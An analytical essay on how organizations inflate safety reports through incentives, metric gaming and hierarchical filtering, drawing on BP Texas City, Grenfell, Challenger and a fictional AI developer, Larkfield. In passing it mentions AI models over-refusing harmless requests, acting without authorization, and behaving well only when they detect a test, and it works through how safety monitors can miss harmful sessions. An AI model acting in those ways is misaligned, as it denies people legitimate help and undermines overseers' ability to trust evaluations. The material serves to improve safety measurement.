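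Suppose the Larkfield engineer's tests suggest that a monitor catches 60% of harmful sessions, and she has gathered that her manager expects 90%. If her bonus depends on how close her figure is to the manager's, she does better to report 85% than 60%. The manager then feels more confident because the two estimates nearly agree, even though the engineer based hers mostly on the manager's. If the manager had expected 30%, the engineer would have reported a figure that was too low. The model therefore predicts overstatement only where managers are already too optimistic.

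Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay than to lose honest advice. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disagrees and derives contracts under which the employee both works hard and tells the truth. Both results are theoretical. The blog Overcoming Bias objects that managers in the model should hide their opinions until the employee has reported, whereas real managers with yes men usually make their views clear. It argues that these managers have bosses too, who may think less of a manager whose own staff disagree.

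The model applies best to judgments that no later event will settle. For example, it may never become clear whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold, especially if the developer never releases the system. Larkfield can, however, measure the monitor's catch rate with planted sessions. With that measurement, the manager doesn't need to reward agreement.

### Conscience and the fear of AI

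Many people would feel bad about signing a false safety report. If the Larkfield engineer's conscience adds 8 to the downside of lying, the total downside is 13 and she tells the truth. Conscience probably prevents many false reports, and researchers who interview people about dishonesty are likely to miss these cases.

But believing in one's own honesty is weak protection against false reporting. In a survey of more than 20,000 members of the Army, 93% said their own values lined up well with the Army's, which include honor and integrity. Some of the officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras had lied to get hot showers or timely leave for their soldiers, and thought they were doing the right thing.

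People who joined an AI developer because they fear AI could harm everyone should find it especially hard to sign a false safety report. Some have quit their jobs over such fears. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within the same week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". Two researchers who still lead safety teams at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI far more capable than people behaves as intended.

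Fear for their careers did not silence these people. But they were describing the dangers of AI in general, which Anthropic has long discussed openly. Telling a manager that next week's launch depends on an untested safeguard puts a career at more immediate risk. Resignations also give a skewed picture, because the news covers people who leave in protest but not those who sign and stay. If the most worried staff leave, less worried colleagues will write the next report.

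Each person risks less by speaking as part of a group. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan writes that, partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models.

Fear of AI could even lead people to overstate safety readiness. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are racing to build powerful AI first because they think no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, the other team leader, said in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone who believes rivals are less responsible might decide that a frank report would delay their own company and help a reckless one. The captain who falsified the blast report reasoned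 similarly. In the remarks Nolan quotes, neither Coxon nor Marks alleged that anyone had falsified a safety report for this reason.

Employees may also have a financial reason to report that all is well. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee with $3 million in shares would lose $30,000 if a frank report lowered the price by 1%. The effect of owning shares depends largely on how soon employees can sell. If they had to keep their shares for years, they could have more reason to be honest, because an accident or an exposed falsehood might cost them far more than a frank report. Nolan's evidence concerns pressure on the companies as a whole and does not link any particular safety report to an employee's shares or to a launch date.

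## How can a safety measure improve while safety does not?

*Metric gaming* means raising a measured number without improving what it stands for. When an organization judges people by a number, they can often look as good this way as they would by reporting a faulty safeguard as ready, and they don't have to state anything false. Some people do it deliberately, but others do it in good faith, by working on exactly what their employer rewards.

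After British governments tried to control inflation through targets for the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that this happens because people change their conduct once they know that someone will use their data to control them. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more a society relies on a figure to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the figure, and the more the figure will distort the activity it was meant to track. If teachers drill pupils on old exam papers, the scores become a worse guide to what the pupils know (Goodhart's law), and the pupils also learn less of everything else (Campbell's law).

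### When only one of two tasks counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when rewarding a measured task does harm. In its model, a worker divides effort between two tasks that the employer needs done, but the employer can measure only one of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

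Suppose a safety engineer at the fictional company Larkfield has ten half-days a week. She can spend them getting the model to pass existing safety tests, which Larkfield counts, or looking for new kinds of attack, which it has no way to count. Attackers will use whatever weakness she leaves, so neglecting either task is dangerous. To reflect this, let the protection she provides equal the half-days she spends on one task multiplied by those on the other. Without a bonus, she splits the week evenly, and the protection is 5 × 5 = 25.

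Larkfield then offers a bonus for each half-day's worth of progress on the tests. She knows the search matters, so taking time from it bothers her. The first half-day she takes causes her 1 point of discomfort, the second 2 points, and so on. She moves a half-day from the search to the tests whenever the bonus is worth more to her than the discomfort.

| Bonus per half-day of test work | Half-days on tests | Half-days on search | Protection |
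| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2.5 points | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 4.5 points | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5.5 points | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Her measured output doubles while the protection falls to nothing, and every figure she reports is true.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the measurement is exact, the best bonus for one more unit of measured work is the value of that unit minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. When the engineer splits time evenly between the tests and the search, another half-day on either adds 5 to the protection, and each extra half-day on the tests takes a half-day from the search. The best bonus is therefore 5 − 5 = 0, a flat salary. If the engineer would work longer hours for a bonus, the tests would displace less of the search, and some bonus would be worth paying. If working on the tests made the search easier, a bonus would increase both.

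The result depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus, as most professionals do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer can do better by splitting the tasks between two people. Larkfield could pay one engineer a bonus for test results and another a flat salary to search for new attacks.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had shown a visiting BP executive a "best ever" injury rate.

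Most injuries at a refinery come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which is called process safety, takes different work, such as inspecting pipes and testing alarms. A refinery can therefore lower its injury rate by preventing falls while its pipes corrode.

At BP's Texas City refinery, a safety measure seems to have improved while safety did not. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's 2003–2004 bonus plan. It determined 10% of the bonus, while costs determined 50%. The rate excludes deaths, so it did not count the three workers who died at the refinery in 2004, and BP increased the site's bonuses despite the deaths. Leaks and other releases of material from equipment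 rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

One change to the bonus formula suggests that rewards affected where effort went. The formula included the refinery's completion rate for process safety "action items", such as fixes that followed an investigation, until BP removed it in 2003. The rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since the change. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and bonuses cannot explain the whole decline. Maintenance spending had already fallen 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco.

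The good injury rate also made people less likely to intervene. One of BP's vice presidents later acknowledged that its executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, concentrated on sites with high injury rates and gave less attention to rare catastrophes.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The mistake was sincere, but managers had good reason to question it. In January 2005, consultants told the leaders of one refinery that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. They also noted that injuries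 counted against managers immediately, while the results of skimping on maintenance might appear "on someone else's watch".

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Reclassifying an event so that it no longer counts against you is often quicker than shifting effort. In 2001 the British government began publishing yearly star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other health organizations in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers whose organizations did badly risked public shame and dismissal.

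Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. The number of calls at each response time should fall unevenly after six or seven minutes, but the corrected records had a spike at eight. Chinese provinces' death counts show a similar break at the ceiling officials had to stay under to be promoted. The ambulance services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

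Hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for patients admitted as emergencies. Some staff moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds. A separate target gave emergency departments four hours to deal with each patient, and some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could meet the target. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

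Some of the 19-point difference may have come from honest error. Patients can misremember a wait, and many of the record systems were older than the targets. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organizations and found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement came from gaming.

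The targets also drew effort away from patients they did not count, as the two-task model predicts. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

A company can also arrange a test so that its unchanged product passes. In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. Most of the insulation on the outside walls was RS5000, a combustible plastic board made by Celotex. Official guidance generally ruled out such boards on tall buildings, but Inside Housing, a British trade magazine, describes a "backdoor route" in which a manufacturer could build a large mock wall containing the board and put it through a fire test called BS 8414.

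In this test, technicians light a fire at the base of the wall. The wall fails if sensors five meters above the fire opening record a rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. Celotex's first wall failed in February 2014. Its second passed in May, and Celotex advertised the board as suitable for tall buildings.

Barbara Lane, a fire expert working for the public inquiry, reported that Celotex had added 6mm boards of magnesium oxide, which resists fire, to the second wall. According to Inside Housing, the boards sat between the temperature sensors. The published description of the wall left them out, so customers who followed it would build a different wall from the one that passed. Celotex withdrew the test after the Grenfell fire. The inquiry's final report, in 2024, found that Celotex had placed the boards to make sure the wall passed and had dishonestly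 misled its customers.

Kingspan, a rival manufacturer, had opened this market by relying on a 2005 test of its K15 board. A pass applies only to the exact wall tested, and Kingspan later changed how it made the board. The inquiry found that Kingspan had knowingly made a false claim when it sold K15 for tall buildings in general. Kingspan (2020) had conceded "important process shortcomings" in its submission to the inquiry, particularly over three BS 8414 tests.

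### Why a low count of problems can be a bad sign

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected well-run hospital units to make fewer medication errors. But in her 1996 study of eight units in two hospitals, units whose nurses thought better of their managers had more recorded errors. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A colleague who had not seen the error figures interviewed staff and ranked the units by how open they were, and his ranking closely matched the number of recorded errors. The sample was small and nobody knew the true number of errors, but her explanation fits both results.

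Suppose one hospital unit makes 100 errors a month and reports 60, while another makes 200 and reports 20. A hospital that rewarded low reported counts would promote the manager of the more dangerous unit, and the manager of the safer unit would learn to discourage reporting.

Texas City had the same weakness. The vent system that released the flammable liquid in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three never entered any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

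A rising count is ambiguous too. Reported leaks at Texas City rose from 399 to 607. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, although unfinished safety work and equipment breakdowns also suggested that the plant was getting worse. To interpret a count, an organization needs to estimate how many problems go unreported. It can have outsiders search a sample of records for unreported errors, or plant known faults and count how many are reported.

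### Do targets ever produce real gains?

A manager could object that nothing improves without targets, and England's experience partly supports this. Long waits for treatment had persisted for 40 years. After the star ratings began, the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though more people were coming in. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting over a year for a planned admission. In the parts of the UK without star ratings, the share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

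Most of these figures came from the organizations under pressure. The patient survey is better evidence because hospitals could not edit the answers. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% two years later, so part of the improvement was probably real. An LSE brochure about Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the system worked by focusing managers on waiting times. But the ratings were not a guide to the quality of care. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

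Independent checks, such as the patient survey, are harder to game. It also helps if the people being assessed don't know exactly what the assessors will check. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are on or what speed sets them off. An inspector could publish the procedure for choosing what to check but reveal the choices only afterwards.

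The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, illustrates the value of secrecy. A statistical check of his patients' deaths would have flagged him in 1988, according to a test on historical data. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood think he would have stayed below any threshold he knew about. They therefore recommend unannounced visits and proper data audits as well as statistics.

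The CSB endorses using two kinds of measure together at hazardous plants: counts of failures, such as leaks and near misses, and checks on whether safeguards are in order, such as the share of inspections done on time. Improving both measures without making the plant safer is harder than improving one, but it is still possible because people can tick off an inspection without doing it. Workers at BP's Texas City refinery had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure that they had not completed. If BP had kept paying for completed action items, it would probably have got more repairs and more items ticked off but not done.

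### Safety metrics at AI developers

AI developers' common safety measures can be gamed in the same ways. If Larkfield's model passes 80 of 100 safety tests, adding 100 easy tests that it also passes raises the pass rate from 80% to 90%. Engineers could also train the model on the 20 tests it failed until it handles those exact requests, even if it still fails when someone rephrases them. Or they could run the tests with an extra filter that the customers' version lacks, much as Celotex added its boards. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test. Some of this can happen without intent to deceive, since fixing known failures is part of an engineer's job. Tests written by outsiders after training ends, and run on the version customers get, would be much harder to game. They would still need to be good tests, and some AI capability tests are weak or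 poorly run.

Larkfield could monitor a larger share of activity yet catch fewer harmful sessions if it replaced an accurate monitor with a faster, less accurate one. Suppose the first monitor reads 70% of sessions and recognizes 60% of the harmful ones it reads. If harmful sessions are spread evenly, it catches 42% of them. The faster monitor reads 98% of sessions but recognizes a quarter of the harmful ones it reads, so it catches less than 25%. Reported coverage would rise by 28 percentage points, while the number of harmful sessions getting through would rise by about 30%. Larkfield could detect this decline by planting harmful sessions and counting how many lead a person to act. The test would also reveal if the monitor was raising alerts that nobody had time to read.

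A model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, depends on how skillfully people ask. Larkfield could raise its rate from 90% to 99% on a list of blunt requests, such as direct questions about making a nerve agent, without stopping anyone who splits the question into innocent-looking parts. A better measure would be how long skilled testers need to get dangerous help out of the model. The refusal rate can also rise because the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and turns away a nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal. Larkfield should also track how often the model refuses harmless requests. If both rates rise, the model may just be refusing more of everything.

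## What happens to bad news on its way to the top?

An engineer who finds a failing safeguard usually can't stop a launch herself. She tells her manager, who tells a director, who tells a vice president, and each of them decides what to repeat. *Hierarchical filtering* is the loss or softening of bad news as it passes up through management. It can leave the people at the top much more optimistic than the engineer, even if each person changed the message only a little.

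The economist Gordon Tullock compared passing information up an organization to "whispering down the lane" in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). In this children's game, a sentence gets garbled as players whisper it from one to the next. The economics website Econlib quotes his argument that the error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain.

In a game of telephone, children garble the sentence at random, so some of their mistakes might cancel out. But Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that distortions in an organization often add up, because officials care about their own power, income and security as well as the public good. As a result, officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may receive a picture that is "overly optimistic" and matches what they already believed. Prendergast later derived a similar result for a single employee and manager.

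Downs, who developed the theory at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), offered these claims as hypotheses, not measurements. He was writing about organizations whose output no market evaluates, mostly government agencies but also parts of companies, such as Chevrolet's public relations department. An AI developer's safety team arguably fits too, since customers can't easily judge its work.

### A warning that has to pass five managers

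Suppose a warning at Larkfield has to get through five layers of management, and each layer has an 80% chance of passing it on. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two thirds of warnings are lost even though each manager passes on most of what they hear.

Softening bad news compounds in the same way. If an engineer puts the chance of a failure at 40% and each of five layers of management lowers the figure it receives by a fifth, the chief executive hears about 13%.

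Some hierarchies have more than five layers. Light, in *People On People On People*, counted nine formal layers above nurses at US veterans' hospitals in 2002, and twelve above air traffic controllers. Most of a nurse's warnings should stop well before the top because someone lower down can fix the problem, but the number of layers matters a great deal for the few warnings that only top leaders can deal with.

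| Chance that each layer passes the warning on | Arrives through 5 layers | Through 9 | Through 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| 90% | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| 95% | 77% | 63% | 54% |

This model assumes that each manager decides independently, but real managers react to the same features of a warning. At the other extreme, suppose 80% of warnings are so clear that every manager would pass them on, and 20% are so vague or unwelcome that every manager would drop them. Then 80% of warnings reach the top, compared with 33% when managers decide independently.

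But the missing 20% are now always the same kind of warning, so repeating them is useless. Three engineers who send the same warning up three separate chains have a 70% chance that at least one gets through, provided managers decide independently. If managers all dislike the same warnings, the other two chains will drop whatever the first one drops.

A shared influence can also make every layer less likely to pass on warnings. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive starts berating people who bring problems, as the Navy commodore did over his aircraft radios, and each layer's chance of passing on a warning falls from 80% to 60%. The chance that a warning reaches the top drops from 33% to 8%.

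Removing layers may help less than the table suggests, because the number of layers could also affect what managers pass on. Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe a disagreement between information economists and organizational psychologists. The economists expect middle managers in taller hierarchies to pass more suggestions upward, so that the company doesn't miss a good one. The psychologists expect them to pass on fewer, because they fear being judged and feel they have little control.

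### Twelve green lights

Leaders can get a false impression even when nobody omits or softens bad news. Suppose each of Larkfield's twelve safeguards has a 95% chance of working when needed, and Larkfield rates a safeguard green if that chance is at least 90%. All twelve teams truthfully report green. If failures are independent, the chance that all twelve safeguards work is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. An executive who sees twelve green ratings therefore faces about a 46% chance that at least one safeguard will fail when needed.

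This matters most when each safeguard blocks a different route to the same harm, because an attacker then needs only one of them to fail. If any one safeguard could stop an attack alone, the chance that all twelve fail together is negligible, and the executive is right to feel safe.

Shared causes of failure change how often all the safeguards work and how often backups fail together. Suppose twelve safeguards each work 95% of the time and fail only when the logging system they all rely on fails. All twelve then work 95% of the time, but the other 5% of the time they all fail, including those meant to back each other up. If no two safeguards ever failed at the same time, all twelve would work only 40% of the time. Twelve accurate ratings of 95% could therefore mean that the whole set works anywhere from 40% to 95% of the time, and an executive can't tell from the colors where in that range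 it falls.

Larkfield's mistake is to combine colors instead of probabilities. If three independent safeguards each work 95% of the time, all three work together 86% of the time, so their manager should report yellow under Larkfield's own rule. If he reports green because his three teams did, the managers above him will repeat the error. For all twelve safeguards to work together 95% of the time, each would need to be about 99.6% reliable.

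### Keeping quiet with nothing to lose

People sometimes keep quiet because they fear for their careers, but they also hesitate to pass on bad news when it can't hurt them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed an experiment to rule out other explanations, including the messenger's relationship with the recipient, the messenger's connection with the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. Later research has repeatedly found the same reluctance, and Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls the finding "robust".

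In one test, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, each carrying good or bad news for its addressee. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports that, except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important. The finders didn't know the recipient and had no career at stake. Returning a lost postcard is not much like writing a safety report, but it is worrying that the gap appeared for important messages.

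People who hesitate to deliver bad news may be protecting the recipient more than themselves. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, varied whether the news was good or bad and whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text or by email. People were more reluctant to share bad news, and the channel made no difference. The results fit a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good. An engineer might therefore soften a report because she likes her manager, and a rule against retaliation would not address that motive.

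### Status reports on software projects

Managers of large software projects regularly rate unfinished work as green, yellow or red, much as a safety team might rate its safeguards. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* distinguishes two reasons a rating can be wrong. The manager can misjudge the project (error) or make the report look better than she believes the project is (bias). If a manager recognizes a failing safeguard 80% of the time and reports it honestly in 60% of those cases, she will report it as failing only 48% of the time, before anyone above her has had a chance to change the report.

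People can keep misjudging a project despite plenty of contrary evidence. *Performers, trackers, lemmings and the lost* (Kutsch, Maylor and colleagues, 2011) studied teams running a simulated project. Some teams kept forecasting good results despite performance data and feedback from tutors, until their forecasts collapsed late in the exercise. Others stopped reporting once they realized they would miss their target.

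The best-known estimate of bias should be used cautiously. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), a management article on 14 studies, states that project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That would make about 40% of all reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The article attributes this finding to a review of 56 experienced managers' records. But Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, trace the figure to work that includes *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007). That work grew out of a simulation model, which drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. The 60% figure applied to high-risk projects.

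Keil and colleagues also write that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown, so the 60% is an informed estimate. It is much weaker evidence than the German bank study, which compared thousands of reports with what happened. The version written for executives left out the simulation and the restriction to high-risk projects, a small example of the same filtering.

*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) reports an experiment on why people are reluctant to report bad news about a project. It varied how much damage the project's failure would do and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen, and together these factors explained a significant part of the reluctance. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes another study, in which employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own responsibility or that there was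 still time to fix it. For example, an engineer who finds a fault six weeks before launch may honestly plan to fix it before anyone needs to know, and may still be relying on that plan a week before launch.

Leaders may also get the least reliable information about the projects they care about most. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government computer systems and found that they were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large, important or weakly controlled. One auditor said in an interview that telling an executive to kill a project he had championed for years would probably be "career suicide".

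More scrutiny can make staff less open. Keil and colleagues held 118 interviews with 95 people around nine projects that a US state's oversight board was auditing. When the research began, the board rated eight of the projects green and one yellow. On some projects, staff saw the auditors as unfair and became guarded. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and pressed harder, which made the staff even more guarded. Interviews at one state government can show that this cycle happens, but not how often it happens or whether staff would have reported more honestly without auditors.

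Sometimes the bad news reaches leaders but they don't act on it. In late March 2013, an outside consulting firm warned of many of the problems that later hit HealthCare.gov, the US government's $630 million health insurance website. Some high-ranking White House officials reportedly received a briefing in April, but some lawmakers say Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site launched on October 1 and barely worked for weeks. A White House spokesman later said nobody had anticipated the size of the problems. In an experiment with 60 students, the credibility of the person bringing bad news strongly affected whether readers thought the news was relevant.

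### Feynman's two sets of odds

If filtering is common, people at different levels should see the same organization differently. *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, by Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues, found that among 4,243 employees, those lower in the hierarchy viewed particular company practices less favorably. Filtering could cause that, but managers may also think well of a practice simply because they chose it.

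A much larger gap came to light after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986), by a physicist on the commission that investigated, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew as high as about 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

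In his later account of the inquiry, Feynman (1987) describes informally asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

This is a tiny sample, and the accident may have made the engineers more pessimistic. The estimates also cover different events, since an engine can fail without destroying the shuttle. The engineers didn't all agree, either. Those at the company that built the main engines put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000.

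Feynman had better evidence from the record of earlier rockets. About 1 in 25 had failed (121 of nearly 2,900 flights), and he thought a rate of 1 in 50 might be fair for mature designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but the need to protect a crew isn't evidence that a rocket is safer.

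Management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk per flight was far too low, even judged only by the flights after Challenger, the disaster that prompted the inquiry. NASA flew the shuttle 110 more times and lost one shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of any loss in those flights would have been about 1 in 900. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 67%. NASA had also redesigned the boosters before these flights, so the risk before Challenger was probably higher.

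Feynman suggested two explanations for the gap between the engineers' and managers' estimates. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. It's also possible that nobody had asked them for a number before Feynman did, so the gap doesn't show that the engineers sent 1 in 100 up the hierarchy and that layers of managers cut it a thousandfold.

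### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters. She used the term *structural secrecy* to describe how an organization loses information without anyone meaning to hide it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing work among specialists and reporting through a hierarchy naturally keep safety information from people who need it.

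Suppose one Larkfield team knows that the monitor skips any session longer than eight hours. This hardly matters now, because few sessions last that long. Another team is about to release agents that work overnight. Both teams have told their managers everything that seems relevant to their own work. Someone would have to put the two facts together to see the danger, and that isn't anyone's job. Engineers willing to speak up and managers willing to listen wouldn't help, because nobody knows there is a problem to report.

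Barkett and colleagues see structural secrecy in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where safety information existed but never reached the people with the authority and knowledge to act on it. They argue that AI developers have the same weakness because their safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and information. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how information moves inside a developer. They cite researchers who resigned publicly, saying their companies put products ahead of safety. This is weak evidence of structural secrecy, since those researchers may have told their leaders about their concerns and lost the argument.

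### When does a summary become a distortion?

No leader can read everything. If Larkfield has 1,000 engineers who each write a page a week, and the chief executive has time to read 20 pages, someone has to leave out 98% of what they wrote. An article on the libertarian site Mises Wire sets out the usual defense of hierarchy, which is that managers at each level pick out the most important information from below and pass it on. Tullock objected that this works only if each official gains by passing on the best summary, and that officials often gain more by passing on a pleasant one.

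A summary is misleading if the chief executive would make a different decision after reading the full report. A summary of a 1,000-page report can leave out 900 pages of routine results without being misleading, but omitting even the one page about a failed shutdown test would make it so.

A good summary should also give priority to the most serious problems, even if that makes it unrepresentative. Suppose ten of the 1,000 pages describe serious faults. Twenty pages drawn at random would include at least one of those ten only about 18% of the time, while a manager who ranks pages by how much harm the problems in them could cause can include all ten. The summary will look much gloomier than the average page, but it will be more useful to the chief executive. A manager distorts the summary when he cuts a result more readily because it is unfavorable, even if he has sincerely persuaded himself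 that it is unimportant.

Repeated summarizing can distort a message without any such motive. "The monitor caught 60 of 100 planted sessions, all in English" becomes "the monitor catches 60%", then "the monitor catches most harmful sessions". Each version reasonably shortens the one before, but a chief executive who read only the last would not learn that 40 sessions got through or that nobody tested other languages. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites Downs for the point that a message becomes significantly distorted when many officials condense it in turn. Larkfield could avoid much of this if each layer worked from the original test results rather than the previous summary.

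Downs thought leaders also needed duplicate channels and ways around the middle layers. These let a leader measure how much the official channel distorts information, even though they look inefficient. Larkfield's chief executive could pick five summaries at random each month and compare them with the originals. If managers had distorted a fifth of all summaries, the five would have a 67% chance of including at least one distorted summary.

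## Can an organization believe its own inflated report?

Even if Larkfield's managers passed every engineer's assessment upward unchanged, the chief executive could still receive an inflated report, because the engineers themselves may underestimate the danger. Careful, honest people can make this mistake. One way it can happen is through the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety norms because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the Challenger seals.

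### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 pressure test, before any shuttle had flown, the joint bent open when it should have closed, which loosened its grip on the rings. Thiokol doubted that the opening mattered much, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to the second. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although it wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once pressure had built up.

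On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The reviews before the next flight did not discuss the damage. In late 1982 Marshall's managers conceded that the backup might not work and changed the joint's classification. The joint now broke a NASA rule on backups, so headquarters signed a waiver less than a week before the next launch. Managers at both organizations still believed the backup would almost always hold.

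After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, the engineers attributed the damage to thin jets of gas coming through holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test. NASA accepted further damage on the basis of that 0.005-inch margin.

The leak check done before each flight was making holes in the putty. Technicians pumped air between the rings, and NASA had raised the pressure so that the putty couldn't mask a bad seal. The higher pressure blew more holes. The main joints between segments had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of missions had a problem there. Both NASA and Thiokol knew of the link, but they kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the primary ring could seal.

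In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Soot got past primary O-rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that it could happen again, but called the condition "acceptable". At the top-level review, a single chart that didn't mention temperature replaced an 18-page analysis.

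That April a ring in another kind of joint, at the nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The ring had never sealed, and only the backup had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's.

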